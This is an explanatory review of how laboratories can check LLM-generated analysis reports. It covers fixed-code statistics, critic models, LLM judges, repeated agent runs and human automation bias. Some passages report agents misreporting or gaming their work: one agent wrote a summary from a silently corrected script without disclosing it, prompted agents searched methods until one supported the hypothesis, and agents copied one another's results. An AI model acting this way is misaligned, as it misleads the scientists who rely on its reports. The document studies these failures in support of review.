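Expert knowledge mattered because Rwp, a measure of overall misfit, does not show which peaks are important. The absence of a small peak may hardly change Rwp, yet it can disprove the claim that a compound is ordered. A peak of the same size from a minor impurity may not matter. Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World that until AI systems can handle disorder, "a knowledgeable human is needed" to work out what the laboratory has made.

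The A-Lab team included materials scientists, who had fitted some of the patterns by hand, and the article had passed peer review, but this expert involvement did not prevent the dispute. Several of the disputed results came from human decisions, such as replacing an ordered structure with a disordered one and still counting the result as a success. Leeman and colleagues instead asked whether a known compound could explain each pattern. A reviewer of an LLM's report can similarly ask whether a known explanation would fit the data.

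Szymanski and colleagues stated what they meant by success. A target was new if the ICSD did not contain it, and the A-Lab aimed for a sample that was more than half target. Critics could therefore look up MgTi₄(PO₄)₆ in the ICSD and estimate how much of the Ba₂ZrSnO₆ sample was the target. They could not have tested a vaguer claim, such as "the laboratory found promising materials", in this way. An automated interpretation is easier to check if the software records, before the measurement, which result would count against it. For ordered Mg₃NiO₄, that result would have been the absence of a peak at 21.1°.

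## Automatic checks on generated reports

Software can check parts of a generated report before a person reads it. It can compare each number with the calculation behind it, rerun the calculation, and reject physically impossible results. It is much worse at judging whether a conclusion follows from correct numbers.

### Statistics from fixed code

A laboratory can prevent many calculation errors by keeping the LLM away from the calculations. Liu and Weber (2026), in *AGENTCOUNT*, describe a system that does this for colony counting. Microbiologists spread a diluted sample on an agar plate, wait until the living bacteria have grown into visible colonies, and count them. AgentCount finds the colonies in a photograph with an image model and calculates

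concentration = N / (d · V)

where N is the number of colonies, d the dilution and V the volume on the plate in millilitres. For example, 150 colonies from 0.1 mL of a 1-in-10,000 dilution give 15 million colony-forming units per millilitre.

Fixed code does this calculation, computes the mean, standard deviation and CV of the replicates, and tests whether samples differ. The LLM then receives the results in a structured file, with an instruction to quote those values and not to interpret anything beyond them. If no LLM is available, the laboratory still gets the rest of the report.

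This design stops the LLM from adding up a column wrongly, but the LLM can still miscopy a value or call a decrease an increase. Liu and Weber do not report how often the LLM's text was wrong. They leave to future work a program that compares the text with the statistics.

Fixed code also passes on mistakes from the image model. Liu and Weber tested AgentCount on 57 plates that people had already counted. It classed 35 of them as countable (30 to 300 colonies), but six of those were not, including four that were too crowded. On the other 29 plates, 26 counts were within 10% of the human count. A report on one of the crowded plates would give a precise concentration even though a microbiologist would have rejected the plate, and its text would match the computed value exactly. AgentCount saves a picture with every counted colony marked, so a person who opens it has a good chance of noticing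 the crowding.

### Links from numbers to code

When an LLM writes the analysis code, a reviewer needs to know which code produced which number. *Autonomous LLM-Driven Research* (Ifargan, Hafner and Kishony, 2024) describes data-to-paper, a system that turns a dataset into a complete manuscript. LLM agents choose a hypothesis, write the code and draft the text. Ordinary software runs the code and checks it for common programming and statistical mistakes, and another LLM agent reviews some of the steps.

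In the final version of data-to-paper, every number in the manuscript is a link. A reader can follow it to a table, from there to an output file, and then to the lines of code that created the file. If the text gives a converted value, a note shows the formula.

The tests used models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, so the error rates are out of date. The table shows results from runs without human help.

| Task | Papers | Result |
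|---|---|---|
| Choose and answer a question about one of two simple datasets | 10 | 2 had major errors |
| Repeat a published study of a policy change in newborn intensive care | 10 | All analyses were correct, but 2 papers misinterpreted them |
| Build and compare many models that predict how deep to place a child's breathing tube | 10 | 90% had errors |
| The same task with fewer models to compare | 20 | 10–20% had errors |
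| Analyse infections in health workers, from two files with uneven time intervals | 4 | Major errors in handling the data |

In the infection task, the system merged the two files incorrectly or combined the time intervals in a way that distorted the data. People could prevent this with about 15 short comments during a run. Ifargan and colleagues add that this help depends strongly on the person's expertise.

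The two bad papers on simple datasets show the limits of tracing numbers. In all ten papers, the tables correctly represented the output of the analysis. But one of the bad papers drew conclusions that went beyond the data, although its statistics were sound, and the other used a faulty analysis to claim that politicians' parties were related to their interactions on Twitter. Both papers could have had these flaws even if every number had a working link to its code. The team added the links after generating the papers in the table, so the error rates do not show how much the links help reviewers.

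### A checking procedure

The checks below start with the easiest and most certain, so that nobody spends time explaining a number that turns out to be wrong.

1. Match every number in the text to a computed value. The program should compare each number with one particular result, not search the whole output for it. If the output contains 40 different whole percentages between 0 and 99, a randomly invented percentage has a 40% chance of matching one of them. The program also has to allow for rounding.

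2. Rerun the code on the original file, in a fresh session. This exposes results that came from an older script or from data that someone has since changed. When Liu and Weber had an agent recalculate 241 values from two of their own published studies, it found that the archived file for 48 of them held only one of the two trials behind the published figures. A rerun cannot expose a wrong formula, because it repeats the formula.

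3. Check units, sample counts and physical limits. The carbon balance in the fermentation example belongs here. A program can also count the rows before and after it merges two files, which can reveal errors like those in the infection task.

4. Test whether the wording fits the statistics. "Increased" requires a positive difference, and "significantly" requires a p-value below the limit the laboratory has set. "Caused" requires a controlled comparison. "Had no effect" requires enough data to rule out an effect that would matter, which a p-value above 0.05 does not show. Software can find these words and check the simpler conditions, but a person may have to decide whether a comparison was properly controlled.

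5. Look for rival explanations. An LLM can suggest some, and software can test any that the data already cover. For the rest, someone has to know what happened in the laboratory or run another experiment, as with the strong alkali in the enzyme example.

A clinical study gives examples of errors that the second and third checks could catch. In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 analyse records of patients with an eye disease. In one run, the script crashed, and the agent wrote its summary from a corrected version without disclosing the change. Rerunning the original script would have shown that it did not work.

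In several other runs, the agent reported a hazard ratio of 1.075 for starting vision, while the published analysis gave 1.434. A hazard ratio compares how quickly patients reach an outcome, in this case good vision. The two values are almost equivalent, because the agent's ratio is per letter read on an eye chart and the published ratio is per five letters (1.075⁵ is about 1.44). A reader who overlooked the difference in units would think the agent had found an effect about a sixth as large as the published one.

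### A misleading report with correct numbers

Suppose a food laboratory uses a system like AgentCount to compare six batches of minced beef, with four plates from each. The report states that "batch D contained significantly fewer bacteria than batch B (p = 0.02)". The means and the p-value match the computed results, rerunning the code gives the same values, and the units are right. The word "significantly" would also pass a simple wording check, because 0.02 is below 0.05.

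The problem is the number of comparisons. Six batches form 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 pairs, and the software tested all of them. If the batches are really the same, each test has a 5% chance of giving a false positive. For 15 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95¹⁵ = 0.54

or about 54%. The tests in this example are not independent, because each batch appears in five of them. That lowers the chance to roughly 37% when there are many replicates, which is still far above 5%.

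The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the limit by the number of tests. The new limit is 0.05/15, or about 0.003, so the difference between batches B and D no longer counts as significant. The correction also makes real differences harder to detect. If the laboratory had a reason to compare B with D, it could have named that pair before the experiment and run one test at the usual limit.

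AgentCount compares every pair of samples with Welch's t-test, and Liu and Weber mention no correction for the number of tests. The LLM receives all the results, so it could warn the reader, but a laboratory should not depend on that. Fixed code can count the tests and give the LLM only corrected p-values.

AgentCount also tests the raw colony counts, which can mislead in another way. Suppose one sample gives about 200 colonies at a dilution of 1 in 1,000 and another gives about 40 at 1 in 5,000. Both samples contain the same concentration of bacteria. A test on the counts will probably find a highly significant difference, and the sentence "the first sample produced significantly more colonies" will be true, but most readers would take it to mean that the first sample was more contaminated.

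If all four replicate plates came from one piece of beef, they measure how evenly the technician spread the liquid, not how much the bacteria vary within a batch.

### Critic models and a hallucination rate of zero

Some systems use critics, which are models or programs that score another model's text. *BIOGEN* (Hossain, Shoeibi and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, which interprets groups of bacterial genes whose activity rises and falls together. The system searches for the genes in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and UniProt, a database of proteins. An LLM then writes an explanation from the results.

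BioGen uses three critics to score each explanation. One checks the cited identifiers against the search results, another measures how similar the explanation is in meaning to the retrieved text, and a third looks for unsupported claims. BioGen averages their scores but does not have them rewrite the explanation.

Hossain and colleagues report a hallucination rate of zero on all five of their bacterial datasets. They define the rate as

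H = 1 − (interpretations with at least one verifiable identifier) / (all interpretations)

An identifier could be a paper's PubMed number, for example. An interpretation with ten false claims and one valid PubMed number would therefore count as free of hallucination. The rate of zero means that every interpretation included a source a reader could look up, whether or not that source supported the claims.

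This test is easy to pass. Without any database access, the same LLM had a hallucination rate of 0.10 on ten groups of *Salmonella* genes, so by the published definition nine of its ten interpretations still contained an identifier.

Many of BioGen's sources could not have supported a claim about a particular gene. The team examined 372 records that BioGen had retrieved for the *Salmonella* genes, and 99.7% did not mention the gene they were retrieved for by any of its names. A paper on how *Salmonella* takes up iron may be relevant background, but it cannot establish what a gene does if it doesn't mention that gene. BioGen linked one gene, STM2697, to iron uptake, while the LLM without database access linked it to transcription, the copying of DNA into RNA. No biologist assessed the interpretations, so the study does not show which was right.

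The confidence labels are also easy to misread. BioGen ranks the interpretations in each run by their critic scores and sets the cutoffs at the 33rd and 66th percentiles, so some would get the top label even if every interpretation in the run were poor. In the *Salmonella* run, the scores were so close together that both cutoffs were 0.450, and seven of the ten interpretations were labeled "High confidence". In one *E. coli* dataset, all ten got that label, although their average score was lower (0.353 compared with 0.446).

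It is unclear whether the critics reduced even the narrow kind of hallucination the study measured. In one experiment, searching the databases without critics brought the rate to zero. In another experiment without critics, also on the *Salmonella* data, the rate was 1.000, the worst possible. Hossain and colleagues use the first result to argue that the search prevents hallucination and the second to argue that the critics are needed. They do not explain why the two results differ.

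A critic can also have the same weaknesses as the model that wrote the report. In BioEVAL, the leading models tended to get the same questions wrong, and Epoch AI found in November 2026 that models preferred their own output to better human work. A laboratory that uses a critic should therefore have experts grade a sample of the same reports and publish how often the critic and the experts agreed.

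### What LLM judges reward

In *Automatic Engineering Report Generation Using Multi-Agent Systems and Large Language Models*, a master's thesis at the truck maker Volvo, Nihlstrand and Lundberg (2025) compared an LLM judge with experts. They took the logbooks from a truck test and obtained three reports on the test, one written by a single LLM, one by a team of LLM agents, and one by a person. Volvo engineers and a judge based on GPT-4o scored each report from 1 to 7 on five qualities.

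| Report | Engineers, average | LLM judge, average | Engineers, factuality | LLM judge, factuality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single LLM | 3.78 | 4.88 | 1.50 | 3.47 |
| Team of agents | 3.60 | 4.54 | 2.80 | 4.11 |
| Human | 5.64 | 3.74 | 6.20 | 2.91 |

The engineers rated the human report best by a wide margin, but the judge rated it worst. They disagreed most on structure and factuality, and agreed more closely on fluency.

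Nihlstrand and Lundberg attribute the disagreement over factuality to what each side could check. The judge compared the reports with the logbooks, so it had no way to confirm what the human author had added from other knowledge. The engineers could recognise those additions as correct. A laboratory would have the same problem if a scientist's report mentioned that a plate had stood on the bench for five minutes. A judge with only the data file might mark that fact as unsupported, even though it could be the most important one in the report.

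The engineers also wanted more analysis. One said the generated text was closer to a management summary than a technical report. The agents had little to analyse because the logbooks mostly recorded faults and repairs. The agents also could not interpret the plots.

The study covered only three reports and about five engineers, so it cannot show how often judges and experts disagree. Its judge is also an old model. It does show that a judge can score consistently and still judge poorly, since the judge's scores varied much less than the engineers' did.

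### Several agents, one dataset

Repeating an analysis is a useful check because it needs no answer key. If each run has a 20% chance of being wrong and mistakes are independent, a majority of three runs will be wrong about 10% of the time. Large differences between runs are also a sign that the answer depends on choices the laboratory may not have noticed.

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) measured these differences in 4,946 runs. They gave each agent one of three datasets, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, but let it choose the method. The datasets covered red cards in football, programmers working with AI, and surveys of American voters. On the voter data, some runs that passed an audit by another LLM found a positive effect and others found a negative one.

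The wording of the prompt strongly influenced the agents' conclusions. The team told some agents that the hypothesis was implausible and encouraged others to search for an analysis that supported it. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed between these two groups by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Simply calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. A laboratory should therefore ask an agent to "compare the two media" rather than to "find evidence that the new medium is better".

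The auditor read the complete record of each run and passed 67% of them. It rejected more than half of the runs in which agents had been looking for support, compared with about a fifth of the others. This narrowed the gap without closing it, because an agent can try many acceptable methods and report the one that gives the desired answer. Each method may be valid on its own, but searching through them creates the same problem as the 15 tests on minced beef.

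In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), 150 Claude agents tested six hypotheses on the same stock-market data. For one hypothesis, about the yearly change in trading volume, the middle half of the agents' estimates covered a range of 10.7 percentage points. Nearly all of this variation came from whether the agents measured volume in dollars or in shares. Among agents that made the same choice, the range was at most 0.25 points.

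Such a result is more useful to a laboratory than an average of all 150 answers because it identifies the choice that matters. A person can then decide which measure fits the question. Similarly, the yield in the fermentation example depended on which sample the calculation used.

Gao and Xiao then had other AI agents review the reports, and the agents that had written them made revisions. The spread of their estimates hardly changed. When the agents instead saw the five top-rated reports, their estimates moved much closer together, mainly because they copied the methods in those reports. That agreement is weak evidence that the methods were right. Repeated runs also need separate workspaces, because in early trials without them, agents found and copied one another's results.

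A laboratory can find the important choices with fewer than 150 agents. Gao and Xiao also built a system in which one agent lists the possible methods, another removes the invalid ones before anyone has seen a result, and a third runs the rest. They applied it to ten published studies in management and economics, at a cost of tens of dollars each. For two of the studies, none of the valid methods supported the published conclusion. The ten studies mostly used data from outside a laboratory, where analysts have many ways to adjust for differences between groups. A controlled experiment usually leaves fewer choices.

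A fixed list of analysis choices can miss important ones. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that Bertran and colleagues found that about a third of 1,120 items recovered from their agents' analyses did not fit their list of categories, and that one unlisted decision changed a conclusion.

Specifying the method in advance can reduce the spread of estimates. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team that had studied the football data, the agents' estimates clustered around that team's result.

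### The same mistake in every run

Repeating an analysis does not reveal errors that every run shares, as in the drug-discovery tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 failed every time. The eye study by Wu and colleagues shows how this happens. The data came from 7,802 eyes treated at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, and the published analysis served as the answer key. In nine runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 received only the aims, then wrote and carried out its own plan. There were three separate runs in each of three settings, which ranged from a chat window to a largely independent agent.

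For one question, the correct group contained 5,978 eyes, but seven of the nine runs used 5,794. In at least six of those seven, the code included only values above a limit instead of those at or above it, which dropped 184 eyes. The code ran without an error message. Because the same mistake occurred in separate sessions, a majority vote across the nine runs would have chosen the wrong number.

This error removed only 3% of the eyes and hardly changed the median time to good vision. But in another dataset, many samples could lie exactly on the limit, and the same error could do more damage.

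In nine further runs, the agent received a detailed plan, which corrected the group size in nearly all of them. But the agent repeatedly made a different mistake by putting the number of injections in the statistical model, despite the plan's instruction to leave it out and the reasons given. Four of the eight runs that finished gave a hazard ratio between 1.22 and 1.26 for starting vision, instead of about 1.43. Wu and colleagues conclude that reviewers should check the formula in the code, since the code may not follow even a good plan.

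Checking the summaries' numbers against the code's output would not have caught these errors, because in nearly all the runs the summaries accurately reported what the code had produced. One run reversed the direction of an effect and found that eyes with better starting vision kept good vision for a shorter time. The agent called this result paradoxical and confidently explained it, where an eye specialist would have suspected the code.

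The agent could do more checking than it did by default. In the original runs, it never tested whether the data met the statistical model's assumptions. When Wu and colleagues later asked for such tests, it carried them out in 17 of 18 runs. The researchers also found that the published analysis used as the answer key had violated one of those assumptions and had not allowed for patients who contributed two eyes, so an agent that matched it perfectly would have repeated both weaknesses.

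The study covers one model and one dataset, so other models may make different mistakes. A laboratory can still make shared errors easier to find by changing what the runs have in common, such as the model, the programming language used for the second analysis, or the wording of the task. For example, two of the three runs by the most independent version of the agent found the correct 5,978 eyes.

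A more direct test is to run the code on a small file with a known answer. Suppose the plan is to include cultures with an OD of at least 0.20. The laboratory could make a file of three invented cultures, with ODs of 0.19, 0.20 and 0.21. Correct code keeps the last two, but code that mistakenly requires an OD above 0.20 keeps only the third, and rerunning it doesn't change the result.

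## How well people find errors in AI-written analyses

Software often can't check whether a conclusion follows from the data, so laboratories usually rely on a person to review the report. Review protects against errors only if the reviewer notices them. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, professionals often missed errors in AI output, even after training or a warning. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it enough.

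The evidence comes from doctors, pathologists and marketing staff, and from biologists who checked an agent's work on their own images. None of these experiments gave laboratory scientists a complete LLM-written report with known errors.

### Experiments with known errors

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors would correct AI-written replies to patients. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 primary care physicians received 18 patient messages with draft replies, and four of the drafts contained errors. According to epocrates, 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to address each error adequately, a detection rate of 25–35%. The doctors sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Medical Economics reports that all but one of them sent at least one faulty reply.

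The task resembles reading a finished laboratory report, because in both the reviewer receives fluent text and has to decide whether to change it. But every doctor worked from AI drafts, so the study can't show how many errors they would have made in replies they wrote themselves.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* was a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

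In one trial, doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received some flawed advice. This difference understates the harm, because only three of the second group's six cases came with flawed advice. If those doctors matched the first group on the other three, they must have scored about 62% on the flawed ones. The trial is good evidence that wrong advice makes trained people reason worse. A laboratory reviewer may have a harder job, since a data file, unlike a written case, often lacks the facts needed to explain the results.

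In the experiment closest to data analysis, *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025), ten marketing and sales professionals looked for flaws in eight analyses of sales data produced by a Llama model. None of them were data analysts, and they saw a description of the methods and results but not the code. Every task included a warning that the AI often makes mistakes, and the three best reviewers earned a bonus. The reviewers did not find any of the flaws consistently, and every reviewer missed some that could have led to bad decisions.

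In one task, the model had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000. Five of the ten reviewers noticed. When Virk and Liu gave a new group an answer with the same flaw but set out in separate steps, eight of nine noticed. When each step also included alternative methods, four of nine noticed, perhaps because the extra technical text distracted them. A scientist would know more about statistics than these reviewers, but a report that tests one temperature and recommends it as the best in a range has the same flaw, and clear steps are an easy way to make it visible.

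People do much better with some other kinds of error. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test with 200 radiology reports that contained planted omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right. Senior radiologists found 89.3% of the errors, GPT-4 found 82.7%, and less senior radiologists found 80.0%. A reader can spot many such errors from the text alone, such as when a report mentions the left lung in one sentence and the right lung in the next, but a wrong explanation may contradict nothing else in the report.

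Scientific peer review is probably a better guide to how often people catch reasoning errors. In controlled trials summarised in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), reviewers found a quarter to a third of the errors or weaknesses researchers had inserted into manuscripts, and training helped little.

### Time pressure, first impressions and experience

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) examined what makes automation bias worse. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an estimate from an AI. The AI, an image model rather than an LLM, was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

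The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a DNA test. In 38 of 560 judgements (7%), an expert who had been right alone followed the AI to a wrong answer. In 29 others, following the AI corrected an expert's wrong answer. Following the AI therefore did slightly more harm than good for this decision, although the experts' estimates became more accurate on average. The 7% understates how often wrong advice misleads experts, because the AI was right in many of the 560 judgements.

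For half of the images, the experts had only ten seconds. Wrong advice overturned correct judgements equally often with and without the time limit, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth with it (28 percentage points off on average, compared with 19 without). The experts also relied more on the AI under the time limit.

Seeing a number can pull a person's estimate towards it, which psychologists call anchoring. In their final estimates, the pathologists gave the AI's number almost as much weight as their own earlier one. The effect was weaker, but still present, when the AI was inaccurate. Similarly, a reviewer who first reads that a new medium raised biomass by 8% may find it hard to look at the fermentation data without that figure in mind.

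More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience gave only limited protection. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Laboratory staff could come to trust an LLM in the same way after months of good reports.

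*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that AI explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. People also defer to AI more when its answer is harder to check. This is a particular problem with LLM reports, because the explanations are the hardest statements to check and the model can give a fluent reason for each one.

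### Access to the raw data

Scientists who can see the original data can check a report against it. In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues (2026) watched ten biologists use Claude Science, an analysis tool from Anthropic, on their own tissue images. All ten went back to the images to check the tool's work. They also agreed that a full explanation and the code would not be enough to make them trust a result they couldn't see.

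The scientists' knowledge of the samples helped them find errors. One had described the image channels to the agent in the wrong order, but noticed and corrected the mistake after looking at previews of the images. Another knew that an antibody had run out during the experiment, so one channel was only a negative control. An outside reviewer with the same files could have mistaken the missing signal for a biological result.

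However, getting a useful view of the data took effort. The agent produced 75 figures, none of them interactive, and four scientists opened the images in a separate viewer. One scientist spent 24 minutes on failed attempts and corrections before getting a working view through the agent's script. Many checks were brief. Hugie and colleagues recorded 104 glances, 75 close inspections and 22 cases of a scientist returning to the same result.

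Even an expert with the raw images can explain an error away. An agent used an unsuitable method to outline cells, which made some look unusually large. One scientist noticed their size but decided it was normal for the tissue. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same scientist named large cells as a reason to question a result. The study did not assess whether the finished analyses were correct, so it gives no error detection rate.

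Reviewers often have less to work with than these biologists did. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 automated research systems, mostly for computing research. They found that code was public for 83% of the systems, but the random seeds or step-by-step records needed to reproduce a run were public for only 38%. In the A-Lab dispute, by contrast, outsiders could challenge the claims because the diffraction patterns were public.

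### How many errors survive a review

Nobody has measured how many errors scientists catch in LLM-written laboratory reports, so a simple calculation can only illustrate what different detection rates would mean.

Suppose a report has 40 statements and 20.6% of them are wrong, the overall rate that evaluators found in Kosmos's reports. The report then contains 40 × 0.206, or about 8, wrong statements. A reviewer who catches 70% of them leaves about 2.5. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one survives is

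1 − (1 − 0.206 × 0.30)⁴⁰ = 0.92

or about 92%. The next table repeats the calculation for a reviewer who catches fewer errors, as in the study of patient messages, and for one who catches about as many as the senior radiologists did.

| Errors caught | Errors left, on average | Chance that at least one is left |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5.8 | 99.8% |
| 70% | 2.5 | 92% |
| 90% | 0.8 | 57% |

The reviewer would have to catch about 92% of the errors to give the report even a 50% chance of having none left. This assumes that errors are independent, but real ones are not, since one mislabelled column can make ten statements wrong. If errors cluster like this and their average number stays the same, more reports would be entirely correct, but the others would contain more errors on average.

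A laboratory could measure its own detection rate by planting a few known errors in reports before review and removing them afterwards. If reviewers found 6 of 20 (30%), the 70% in this example would be far too high for that laboratory.

Some of the errors that reviewers miss matter more than others. A wrong decimal in a background table may change nothing, while a wrong explanation can misdirect the next month's experiments. Suppose that eight of the 40 statements are explanations or recommendations and that 42.1% of these are wrong, the rate for Kosmos's interpretations. The other 32 have an error rate of 15.7%, the rate for Kosmos's remaining statements. One reviewer spreads the effort evenly across all 40. Another spends most of the time on the eight, and so catches 90% of the errors there but only half of the errors in the other 32.

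| | Even review | Focused review |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong explanations and recommendations left | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Other errors left | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Chance that a wrong explanation or recommendation is left | 66% | 29% |

The focused reviewer misses slightly more errors in total but is less than half as likely to pass on a wrong explanation or recommendation. The detection rates are assumptions, and the gain depends on whether extra time helps a reviewer see a rival explanation. The reviewer also has to check the values behind each explanation, which for "acetate inhibited growth" would include the acetate, glucose and oxygen readings.

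### Reading, analysing first or sampling

Reading the finished report is the quickest form of review, but it is the most exposed to anchoring and relies on errors looking wrong to the reader. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) describes a study in which 22 professional analysts first checked what the AI had done and turned to the data once something seemed off. Reviewers may therefore never check the data behind a report that is wrong but well written.

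People who check an analysis by reading it are especially likely to miss omissions. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, points out that a reviewer can correct an error on the page but has to recognise what is absent. Virk and Liu found that reviewers were more likely to notice a wrong step than a missing one. In the fermentation example, a report on the new medium could be accurate in every sentence and still omit that the culture in that medium had started with twice as many cells. A fixed list of questions about controls, replicates, calibration and starting conditions would help, because the reviewer would not have to think of them while reading.

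Reviewers can instead analyse the data before seeing the report. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* cites experiments in which people relied less on wrong AI answers when they had to engage with the task first, although this took more effort. A reviewer need not repeat the whole analysis. For the fermentation, it would be enough to plot the four columns and the oxygen log, then write down why growth seems to have slowed. A reviewer who has already noted that the glucose ran out at 7.7 hours is less likely to accept an explanation based on acetate.

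*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested a similar order with teaching videos. Twelve experts scored the videos alone, then saw an AI's scores, some of which the researchers had changed by at least two points on a five-point scale. Given one altered score and one accurate score, the experts would agree more with the accurate one about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The unaltered scores also made the experts' own ratings more accurate. However, all the experts scored the videos alone first, so the study doesn't show how much that order contributed to the results.

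A person's independent analysis can also contain the same error as the AI's. Hugie and colleagues cite another study of 28 pathology experts, who gave more weight to inaccurate AI estimates when the estimates matched their own initial errors. If a scientist and an LLM both rely on the textbook account of acetate, their agreement adds little evidence that their interpretation is correct.

Reviewing a random sample of statements is a good way to decide whether a report needs a full review, but it leaves too many errors unfound to correct the report. Suppose that eight of the 40 statements are wrong, and a reviewer checks ten at random and recognises every error among them. The reviewer will find only two of the eight errors on average, but has a 92% chance of finding at least one. Over many reports, random sampling also gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate, provided the reviewer's checks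 are accurate. If people check only the reports that look suspicious, they can't learn how often the others are wrong.

Software can choose what people check when the aim is to find as many errors as possible. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) tested this with a program that ranked records by how suspicious they were, using artificial datasets in which 15% of the records were wrong. Checking the top 10% of the list would find 64% of the errors, while checking a random 10% would find 10%. The result is close to the maximum, since a tenth of the records could contain at most two thirds of the errors. But the program tended to miss errors with plausible values, and it examined data records, not explanations. A laboratory that uses such a ranking should also check a small random sample from the bottom of the list.

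### Should a person review every report?

Some researchers want people to interpret all results themselves. Le Cong, a Stanford University researcher, told the biotechnology magazine GEN that scientists should set the aims and limits of an experiment, govern its risks and interpret its results, while AI carries it out. Cong warned, "If AI can interpret everything, then it will start to generate fake stuff". The main argument for this is that scientists have practical knowledge and memories of the experiment that the AI lacks, as the biologists with the missing antibody showed.

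In *Enhancing Clinical Workflow Efficiency in Flow Cytometry Reporting with LLMs* (2026), a model drafted reports on blood cells. It was comparable to expert pathologists in identifying and commenting on abnormal cell counts, and it saved time for one pathologist, but it was less reliable on rare abnormalities. Automation bias does the most harm in this situation, where a reviewer sees mostly good drafts and has to stay alert for the rare bad one.

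The opposing argument is that people cannot keep up. Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, reports that the A-Lab now works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) calls checking the current bottleneck, because people can verify AI results only to a very limited extent. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) says that verifying an agent's workflow for a complex physics analysis can be as challenging as writing it by hand.

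Review may become a formality even if the laboratory still requires a signature on every report. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues for human oversight but acknowledges that it could become nominal as AI improves. A signature from someone who only glanced at the report can do harm, because later readers will assume an expert checked it.

People may also add little where software already checks well. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to leading AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71, far more than the quarter to a third that human peer reviewers found in other papers, though the errors may not have been equally hard to find. All the systems together found 93. Litvak did not count false alarms, so a system that objected to every sentence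 would have scored 100. Combining the systems' results also combines their false alarms, which a person would have to sort through.

The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Human readers also struggle with omissions, so neither human nor AI review is enough on its own. The person who ran the experiment has the best chance of knowing what is missing.

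In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested a hybrid of AI, fixed software and human review in social science. Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed questions and drafted papers from four large datasets. In the hybrid version, fixed code prepared the data and ran the statistics, and a person had to approve the question, the study design and the final paper. Three experts, who did not know which version had produced each paper, found critical failures in 16% of 100 hybrid runs and 72% of 100 runs without these controls.

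Much of the improvement came from stopping bad papers rather than producing good ones. Zhu and colleagues did not count a run as a failure if the human reviewer refused to approve it because of a flaw. In the hybrid version, 35% of runs still had a study design that could not support the causal claim, but only 16% counted as failures. Refusing to act on a weak explanation is useful for a laboratory, but it leaves the original question unanswered.

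A smaller experiment separated the effect of fixed code from that of human approval. The table shows the share of the 20 runs in each cell that failed.

| | With human approval | Without human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by the LLM | 45% | 70% |

Human approval reduced failures by 25 percentage points when the LLM wrote the code, but by only 15 points when the code was fixed. These results weakly suggest some overlap between human approval and fixed code, since people had fewer failures left to prevent once the code was fixed. Zhu and colleagues tentatively interpret them instead as a sign that the two measures strengthen each other. The 15-point reduction represents only three runs, so chance could explain the difference.

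The timing of the approvals may be as important as their number. People had to approve the question and the design before seeing the final estimates, so an attractive result could not influence those decisions. In a fermentation laboratory, a scientist could likewise approve the comparison, the sampling times and the rule for excluding runs before the agent opens the data. Software could then check the routine numbers, and the scientist would review the explanation before anyone changed the medium.

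## Review requirements in regulated and accredited laboratories

Whether a laboratory must have a person review an LLM's interpretation depends mainly on what the interpretation is for. Exploratory academic research falls outside most of the rules described here. For example, no medicines regulator requires an expert to approve a university group's explanation of why a culture stopped growing. The group must still follow rules on biosafety, animal research and patient data, and a journal or funder may set conditions on the use of AI.

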